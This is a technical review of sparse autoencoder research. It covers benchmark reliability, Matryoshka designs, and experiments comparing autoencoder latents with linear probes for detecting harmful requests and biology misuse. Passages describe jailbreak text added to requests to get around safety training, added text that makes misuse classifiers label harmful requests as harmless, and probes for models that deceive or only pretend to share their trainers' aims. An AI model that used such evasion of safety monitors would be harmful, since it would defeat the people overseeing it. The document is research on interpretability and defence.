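Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works on data without a built-in bias. The researcher trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, attorney and dentist. For each class, they zero the latents that matter most to its probe and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. TPP is the average loss for the targeted probe minus the average loss for the others. If zeroing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the difference for the attorney class is 0.17.

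SCR and TPP set latents to zero because this removes a concept only if the researcher has found nearly all the latents that carry it. Strongly changing a few latents, by contrast, can alter a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

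RAVEL is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues later ran on their frozen autoencoders. A trained mask selects which latents to copy from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. The test uses 500 entities (cities and Nobel laureates) and 90 sentence templates that the model completes accurately. After each edit, the researchers turn the latents back into an activation, put it into the model and let the model continue the text. The score has two halves, cause and isolation. Cause is how often the target fact changes, and isolation is how often the other facts stay the same.

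### Better reconstruction without better scores elsewhere

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They compared seven training methods: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which gradually brings the sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

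On Gemma, with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the methods differed clearly on loss recovered, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. The other measures often ranked them differently. P-annealing did better than the gated design on absorption. Matryoshka, fifth on loss recovered, did best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL when L0 was between about 40 and 200. ReLU did worse than the other methods on five of the eight measures, but it had the best single-latent probing scores when its L0 was above 200.

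Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and the interpretability score for every method. But they worsened absorption for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and worsened SCR for most methods other than Matryoshka. The same pattern appeared in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have up to a million latents.

Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they removed to check whether SCR fell only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Most methods still got worse as the dictionary grew. They suspect that larger dictionaries split and absorb concepts, so a fixed number of latents no longer captures a whole concept. A researcher who chose a dictionary by reconstruction and interpretability scores would have picked the largest one, and would probably have found it harder to isolate a concept.

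Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method that learned its own directions for each attribute scored 0.87, which they report as a ceiling. They kept such tasks to compare autoencoders with one another on a wide range of properties. SAEBench results can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another at a task, but not that an autoencoder is the best tool for it.

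They also trained TopK autoencoders on a trained Pythia model of about a billion parameters and on an untrained copy. The autoencoders from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on the interpretability score, which fits what Heap and colleagues had found. But the autoencoders from the untrained model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because probes on an untrained model start from a much lower accuracy.

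### Why nested dictionaries reduce absorption

The Matryoshka result is the clearest evidence in SAEBench that reconstruction can mislead, and the design shows why. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a series of dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. With 65,536 latents in total, the first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

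Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, plus a small term to revive dead latents.

Suppose that the activation for "snake" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "snake", and that the smallest dictionary contains only the S latent. If the S latent is active, the small dictionary misses only the snake direction, and its squared error is 1. If the snake latent in the larger dictionary has absorbed the S direction, the S latent stays off and the small dictionary's error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases, so absorption would let an ordinary autoencoder use one fewer active latent without increasing its error, whereas in a Matryoshka autoencoder it adds 1 to the reconstruction loss.

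On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token, Matryoshka autoencoders explained 70% of the variance and had an absorption rate of 0.05, while BatchTopK autoencoders explained 72% and had a rate of 0.49. Matryoshka autoencoders needed one latent on average to capture a first letter, and BatchTopK autoencoders needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" because a separate latent responded to it instead. A much larger Matryoshka autoencoder had both a Lily latent and a general latent that still responded to "Lily".

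The inventors designed the method to prevent absorption, so its gain on that measure is less surprising than its gains on probing and SCR. Two of them, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also worked on SAEBench. The nested training took about 50% longer. The method's advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and it had no lead on SCR on Pythia 160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run.

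### Known features on a larger scale

SAEBench could not show whether an autoencoder with a better score had found more of the model's features. To fill this gap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it. It has 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions, with about 34 features present at a time. Most of the features belong to trees, where "dog", for example, can be present only if "animal" is, and never together with "bird". Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are far more common than the rest.

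They gave each autoencoder only 4,096 latents, because researchers assume that real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features in a model. They measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true features. They also computed F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a latent's feature is present when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when its feature is present.

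Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what is left of the activation and subtracting its contribution. This gave the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

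No autoencoder detected the known features very well. The best F1 was about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Some defenders of autoencoders attribute the weak results on language models to features that are not simple directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the autoencoders fell short here even though every feature is a direction by construction. However, real features may not be arranged like the artificial ones, and the researchers had to guess how many artificial features to include and how strongly to relate them.

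Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking also conflicts with that of Korznikov and colleagues, in which Matryoshka recovered the features worst of four designs at 20 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka did worse at low L0, where many of its latents died, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rankings can apparently depend on training details even when the true features are known.

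### How much a score changes when nothing else does

David Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, then audited its measures of general quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He tested sparse probing, SCR, TPP, the interpretability score and RAVEL. He also tested a second version of sparse probing, added to SAEBench after publication, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and a more carefully tuned probe. He left out absorption because it diagnoses only one fault, and unlearning because it needs a chat model.

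He first ran each measure five times on a single Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores was therefore noise in the measure. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders that each have one run must differ by more than about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs.

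| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
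| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

TPP is worst when few latents are removed, because the score is then close to zero. At 20 latents, the number used in SAEBench's main results, the score averaged 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. By the same formula, two autoencoders would have to differ by about 0.063, which is more than the average score itself. Averaging several runs lowers these thresholds.

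RAVEL's overall score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varies much less between runs than either one. The mask has to balance changing one fact (cause) against preserving the others (isolation), so a run that scores higher on one tends to score lower on the other, and the errors nearly cancel. Chanin recommends reporting only the average.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma activations. Two used BatchTopK and two used Matryoshka, each with either 50 or 100 active latents. He ran the benchmark on 28 snapshots of each, saved during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, the interpretability score and RAVEL's overall score improved steadily.

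When he removed 50 or more latents, SCR and TPP both fell during training for all four autoencoders. When he removed only 10, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone who used SCR to decide when to stop training would have stopped those two early.

Chanin takes a score that falls during training as a sign that the metric is measuring something other than quality. This assumes that training improves an autoencoder. Absorption is a reason to doubt that, because it lowers the training loss while making latents less reliable. SCR with 10 latents fell for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka, as one would expect if the score were detecting real damage of this kind. Falling scores therefore suggest a bad metric but don't prove it. The comparison with known features is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this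 assumption.

### Similar designs

Researchers usually compare an autoencoder with a slightly modified version, so Chanin also tested four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they sampled at each training step. He trained each variant with three random seeds and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, from the seed and from fluctuations during training.

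The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores, a level that pure noise reached less than once in a thousand simulations. Four of the seven were SAEBench's basic statistics on reconstruction and dead latents. The other three were probing on the 113 datasets with one or five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored best with each training seed. Chanin notes that this would often happen by chance, so it illustrates the problem but isn't separate evidence.

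Nobody knows whether these four variants differ in quality, so a measure that fails to separate them may be right. A measure also isn't necessarily useful because it separates them clearly. Reconstruction error separated them best, but matching pursuit had already shown that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while recovering few features.

The measures also agreed less when the designs were more similar. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across the four very different autoencoders but only 0.08 across the four Matryoshka variants, so a researcher who preferred one variant could probably find some measure on which it came first.

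### Agreement with the right answer

For the last test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench and wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect a particular feature, or either of two features. He then measured the rank correlation between each score and how well the autoencoders recovered the true directions. He could not test the interpretability score or RAVEL this way, since both need real language.

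Sparse probing did reasonably well, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks whose features were common enough for the autoencoder to learn. The correlations were generally weaker for F1, which measures whether latents are active at the right times. Probing also stopped distinguishing between good autoencoders. When probes used 16 latents, nearly all of these autoencoders scored above 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

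With 10 latents removed, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 on features the autoencoders should have learned. On features too rare for them to track, where a good measure should show no relation, its correlation was 0.42. SCR with 10 latents did better, at 0.65, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. When Chanin changed the frequencies or strengths of the artificial features, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation included only five trained autoencoders, so some of that spread is probably noise.

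A different control counts in favour of SCR and TPP. Chanin shuffled the latents' directions in a real autoencoder, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The two probing scores and the interpretability score stayed the same to within noise, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, SCR from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. As with the frozen decoders, good probing and interpretability scores do not show whether the directions are right. This is also true of probing on 113 datasets, the most repeatable measure in the audit.

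### What the audit changes in earlier rankings

Many earlier claims that one design is slightly better than another rest on differences the benchmark cannot reliably detect. A gain of 0.02 in single-latent probing on the original five datasets is within the noise of one run, even without the added variation between training seeds. Karvonen and colleagues had said that these probing scores fell in a narrow range and barely distinguished the designs. They had also advised training autoencoders at several levels of sparsity, which guards against some chance results, but the audit suggests that researchers need several training seeds as well.

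The evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders is weaker than SAEBench made it look, but some of it remains. The TPP results should count for little. The SCR results call for caution but should not be dismissed, because Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents, and at that setting the score still rose with quality on Chanin's main artificial data. Matryoshka's reported lead of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption is also much larger than the noise Chanin measured for SCR. The absorption lead still counts as evidence, although Chanin did not audit that metric. So does Matryoshka's lead in his study with Garriga-Alonso, where the features were known.

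The evidence that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well now comes mainly from the absorption metric, with some support from SCR. Whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK ranks higher hardly matters, since the two performed almost identically even on data with known features.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and keeping the probing scores, the interpretability score and RAVEL's average alongside the usual reconstruction figures. He thinks the 113-dataset version of probing is reliable because of its many datasets and better-tuned probes, and suggests improving the other measures in the same way. For the interpretability score, he also suggests replacing the random sample of latents with a selection that other researchers can reproduce on a new training run.

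## Detecting harmful requests with sparse autoencoders and with linear probes

SAEBench leaves open whether sparse autoencoders are worth using for practical tasks at all. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, who had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, took up that question in 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims, they should already let researchers do something new on an easier problem.

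The team wanted a task with objective results that other people cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders had a plausible advantage. They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, and to test the detectors on requests of a different kind from the training examples. Even if the autoencoder had only come close to a well-built baseline, the team would have seen reason to keep refining it, provided it worked in a clearly different way.

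### What the team predicted

The baseline was a linear probe on the model's activations, which the team called a dense probe because it uses every entry of the activation vector. The alternative was a sparse probe, which uses only one or a few of an autoencoder's latents.

On data like the training examples, the team expected the dense probe to do at least as well as the sparse probe, because it learns from labels and has access to all the information in the activation. They expected the sparse probe to do better on new kinds of data. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that the autoencoder represented each with its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few such latents could fit few accidental patterns in the training data, while a dense probe could combine thousands of numbers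 to fit them.

### The data and the probes

The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution test used other collections, including one of harmless requests that sound harmful and are often refused by chatbots by mistake.

The team also made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. They added jailbreak text, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They made others harmless but kept the alarming words, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the text. The out-of-distribution set used different alterations from the training set. The labels did not depend on whether the model refused the request. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850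 out-of-distribution examples.

They ran the requests through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read the activations at layer 20. A request has many tokens, so a probe needs a rule for combining them. Taking the highest value across the request generally worked best, but reading a single token at the end of the user's message worked almost as well. They suspect that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that point.

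The sparse probes used either the latents whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests or latents selected by a penalty during training. The two selection methods gave similar results.

### What the probes scored

The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

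Probes on a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit even the training examples. Probes on five or more latents came close to the dense probe, and with about 20 they fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on validation data of the same kind. But their performance fell more than the dense probe's when the data changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

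The autoencoders the team had released for the chat model might have lacked latents for what happens in a chat, because they had been trained on the model's activations on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. The team therefore trained new autoencoders on conversations alone, and also finetuned the old ones by continuing their training on the same data. Both changes helped by about the same amount. The best single latent from a finetuned autoencoder came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall finetuning closed only about half the gap.

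Further variations made no reliable difference, including one that added the probe's own examples to the finetuning data. The team also tried resetting some latents to random values before finetuning so that these latents could learn concepts specific to chat. The interpretability score fell, but the probes still performed better than those trained on the original autoencoders. The team thinks the score fell because the reset latents had less training than the ones they replaced, and the score includes them even if they are unrelated to the task.

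### What the reconstruction lost

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. Nobody would use such a probe in practice, but it shows whether the autoencoder preserved the information that the task needs. If w is the list of probe weights, x the activation and x̂ the reconstruction, then

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂).

A linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ computes only w · x̂. If the reconstruction error x − x̂ contains part of the direction for harmful intent, the probe must classify requests without that part or use a substitute signal in x̂. The table shows how much AUROC dropped compared with a probe on the original activations x.

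| Autoencoder | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The 0.048 drop raises the share of request pairs ranked the wrong way round from about one in 1,000, with the dense probe, to about one in 20. On familiar data the loss was more than 25 times smaller, so testing on held-out examples from the same collections would have made it seem that the autoencoder had kept nearly everything relevant. Explained variance would not have revealed the problem either, because it treats every part of the activation alike.

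### Why the prediction failed

The team offered several explanations and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a dictionary that exactly matched the model's concepts would not yield a good sparse probe. This might mean that autoencoders are the wrong tool for concepts people care about, or only that "harmful" is a vague label that depends on who applies it. But if the label is vague, it is surprising that the dense probe worked so well on other people's datasets.

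Alternatively, the concept may be simple but the autoencoder may have learned its components badly or missed some of them, in which case better training might solve the problem. The autoencoder could also have equally good latents for the misleading cues and the real ones, so that nothing would lead a sparse probe to select the real ones. Someone could remove the misleading latents by hand, but the team had in effect already done this by removing the misleading cues from the data.

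Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had worked on SAEBench, thought the experiment did not test autoencoders in the way the team believed. In an exchange about the post, he said that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if the autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing. He thought the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and that the arguments for expecting this had always been somewhat weak. He considered it a fairer test to let a person read the latents' descriptions and choose which ones the classifier may use.

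Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a practical need, so it counts against autoencoders if they fail at it when probes can do it. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly below the probe's, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoders were poor. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform a probe.

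A commenter on the post suggested that the model might have its own concept of harm, which nearly always agrees with the benchmark's labels. A dense probe trained on the labels would learn the benchmark's concept, while a faithful autoencoder would contain the model's. The model's concept is the relevant one for predicting its behaviour, so the commenter proposed testing whether latents predict, for example, whether the model will refuse. The DeepMind experiment could not settle this because its labels did not depend on whether the model refused.

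*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes some of the problem to the encoder. In a toy example, the training data contained concept 1 together with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Autoencoders failed to reconstruct the unseen pair even when their training included the correct answers. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for the few directions that best reconstruct it, recovered all three concepts. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. The argument is theoretical, with small artificial examples, and doesn't show that the same thing happened with harmful requests, where the dense probe did very well on new data.

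### How far to trust the near-perfect probe

Linear probes have done much worse in other tests on harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests in several chat models, then tried them on other datasets. One probe, for Gemma 3 27B, scored 99.4% on data like its training data, but 0.0% on HarmBench and 1.2% on AdvBench, both collections of harmful requests. It scored 89.8% on harmless requests it had not seen, so it was evidently classifying nearly all new requests as harmless. The paper suggests that such probes may learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness.

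The two results are not directly comparable, partly because they use different scores. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but deploying a detector requires choosing a cutoff. Suppose harmful requests in the training data score above 0.9 and harmless ones below 0.1, so an engineer sets the cutoff at 0.5. If the harmful requests in a new dataset all score between 0.3 and 0.45 and the harmless ones score below 0.2, the AUROC is still a perfect 1, but the detector misses every harmful request.

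*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model kept about the same AUROC on two models derived from it, but that a cutoff set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

DeepMind's out-of-distribution set included requests of this kind, and its training set included hard examples of both harmful and harmless requests, which may be why the probe did so well. The experiment is good evidence that the dense probe beat the sparse ones on this task, since both used the same data, but weaker evidence that a linear probe can reliably detect harmful requests.

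### 113 datasets and a fair test of an extra tool

A single task could happen to suit autoencoders poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind experiment, so the studies aren't fully independent.

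They used the autoencoders DeepMind released for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they picked latents by the difference in average activity, as the DeepMind team had, and trained a linear probe on the top 16 or the top 128. The baselines, which all used the original activations, were ordinary logistic regression (the linear probe described earlier), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, a method that combines many decision trees, and a small neural network.

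If researchers try a dozen autoencoder probes and report the one that scores best on the test data, they will inadvertently overstate how well anyone could do without seeing the test answers. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best score on validation data and then evaluated it on the test data. They compared the results of this procedure when only the baseline methods were available with the results when autoencoder probes were added.

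An extra tool can make a practitioner's results worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and an autoencoder probe scores 0.91, so the practitioner picks the autoencoder probe. If logistic regression then scores 0.90 on the test data and the autoencoder probe scores 0.88, the extra option has lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit here, so they moved to conditions in which a good set of concepts ought to help:

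- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They tested on data that differed from the training data, on eight of the tasks.

Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the first three conditions, although the practitioner chose them on up to 40 datasets, partly because the procedure broke ties in their favour. When the labels were wrong or the data had changed, the validation examples were no longer a good guide, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on the changed data.

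### The latent for living rooms

One of the eight tasks was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent, whose automated description mentioned living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

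Another possible reason for the poor results was that the probes relied on irrelevant latents. On three tasks, they asked a language model to rank each probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on the third. These gains were small compared with the loss from the change of data, so most of the problem lay in the relevant latents themselves.

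The latent has the kind of low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured. A linear probe trained only on the same English examples generalized better to French.

### Better reconstruction, similar probes

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether progress on the usual metrics had made autoencoders more useful for probing. They ran all the probing tasks on eight designs from the SAEBench collection, ranging from the original ReLU autoencoder of October 2023 to the Matryoshka autoencoder of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the differences were small compared with the spread and not statistically significant.

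Most of these designs had improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but better scores on this proxy did not clearly lead to better results on the task. The experiment could have missed a small gain. SAEBench did find that Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly better than other designs on sparse probing.

Sparsity mattered more than dictionary size. Probes performed better when the autoencoder had a higher L0 and when they used more latents. Both choices make a probe harder to interpret, so the settings that bring an autoencoder closest to the baselines also reduce the interpretability that was supposed to justify using it.

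### Gains that a better baseline removed

The researchers' own early results had been more favourable to autoencoder probes. In the clearest example, they had read only the last token of each text, which can miss information spread over several tokens, so they tried taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. This raised the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes beat the last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%.

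But the baselines were still reading only the last token. The researchers gave them a comparable ability with a probe that computes

Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q),

where x_t is the activation on token t. The probe learns two directions: v determines what it looks for, and q determines how much weight each token gets. If a text has three tokens with readings x_t · v of 0, 4 and 0, a plain average is about 1.3. If q gives the middle token a weight of 0.8, the result is 3.2, so one relevant word no longer gets lost among irrelevant ones. With this probe among the baselines, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

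Autoencoders kept an advantage on some datasets, but they would rarely be the right choice, and it would be hard to tell in advance when they were. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on autoencoder probes might reverse the result, but they ask researchers to put equal effort into the baselines. They also note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect set of concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

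### Anthropic's classifiers for biology misuse

The improved baseline is also relevant to the main positive result from before these studies. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise requests related to biological weapons, using either latents or the original activations (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

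On synthetic data, classifiers that used the highest value of each latent over the whole request did about as well as classifiers that used activations, or slightly better. On a dataset called "human", the classifiers that used activations did better. The same pattern appeared in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet. These results came from autoencoders trained on extra biology text, much as DeepMind later finetuned its autoencoders on chat.

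The classifier on latents had its largest advantage on a synthetic dataset that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. Its AUROC was 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier on activations. DeepMind had hoped for this kind of generalisation, which contrasts with the failure of the "living room" latent on French. The difference might arise because the autoencoder in Anthropic's test was trained on a mixture that was 90% biology text, or because the classifier could draw on many latents. But the result comes from one dataset on one topic.

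Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the baseline was also too weak. The Anthropic researchers had taken the highest value of each entry of the activation separately over all tokens. This makes sense for latents, because each is supposed to represent something, but a single entry of these activations usually has no meaning of its own. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried that baseline, it worked poorly. On their own task, Smith and colleagues found little benefit from taking the highest value over all tokens.

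Anthropic's results did match DeepMind's on lost information. Where the latents did worse than the activations, adding the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, closed the gap. The error alone performed about as well as the latents or the full activations. The researchers did not investigate why, but suggested that shrinkage leaves a remnant of every latent's direction in the error. They concluded that the activations were a strong baseline and might be the better choice where accuracy matters more than the benefits of latents.

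### Finding faults in the data

Autoencoders were more useful for inspecting a dataset than for classifying it. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues listed the latents that best distinguished DeepMind's harmful examples from its harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, which is how they discovered that question marks separated the two sets. They doubted that they would have noticed this flaw with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data themselves. They also removed other formatting differences, such as texts that ended in brackets.

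The dense probe was trained on data that an autoencoder had helped to clean. On the original data, it would probably have learned to rely on the question marks and done worse on new requests, so the scores understate what the autoencoder contributed. The method also works when the model that will run the detector has no autoencoder, because the fault is in the data and can be found using any model that has a suitable one.

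The Anthropic team had a similar experience with a latent that pushed their classifier towards "harmless". It responded to instructions about formatting academic papers, which were more common in the harmless synthetic examples. The team made three versions of each of 300 harmful requests by adding text that strongly activated this latent. Both the classifier on latents and the one on activations then classified almost all of the 900 results as harmless. Text chosen using the activations fooled the classifiers far less often.

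Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two more datasets. In a set of texts written by people or by ChatGPT, the best latent responded mostly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. In CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to detect bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the result differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, human speakers had disagreed with 13%.

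Linear probes revealed the same faults once the researchers used them to look for those faults. They ran the ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation. A probe trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. Autoencoders still have some advantages. People can look up a latent's description on an existing website, and an autoencoder can expose several separate cues in a dataset, while a probe shows only the one mixture that best fits the labels.

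The CoLA latent also did much better than a probe on the mislabelled sentences. It had never seen the labels, so it could not learn their mistakes. But all the classifiers had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the latent must have made more mistakes than the probe on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the conflicting reports. They argue that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. The evidence on datasets fits this distinction, although simpler methods found the same faults when someone later tried them.

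### The decision to deprioritise autoencoders

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They called the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change. They also cited the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, negative results on steering, and a study by Farrell and colleagues in which autoencoders were worse than baselines at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Known faults of autoencoders, such as absorption and low sensitivity, added to the team's doubts.

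There were few positive results, and the team considered most of those with clear baselines niche or contrived. They argued that if autoencoders were a large step forward, convincing cases where they beat the baselines should be easier to find.

Tom McGrath, another researcher, objected that unsupervised learning, which finds structure without labels, is "the only way to actually learn something new". Marks agreed with much of the team's assessment of autoencoders. He compared them to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at a model but likely to miss things and draw boundaries in odd places. He thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability in general, because a task that a plain linear probe can solve doesn't require understanding the model, so other interpretability methods would have had no advantage there either.

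Marks still saw a use for autoencoders where nobody has the data to train a probe. With the biographies of professors and nurses, a person can read the descriptions of the latents and switch off those for gender without needing examples labelled by gender. But a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the text, had much the same effect. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, not that the idea was wrong. Another commenter doubted that teams would often lack the data, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect it instead.

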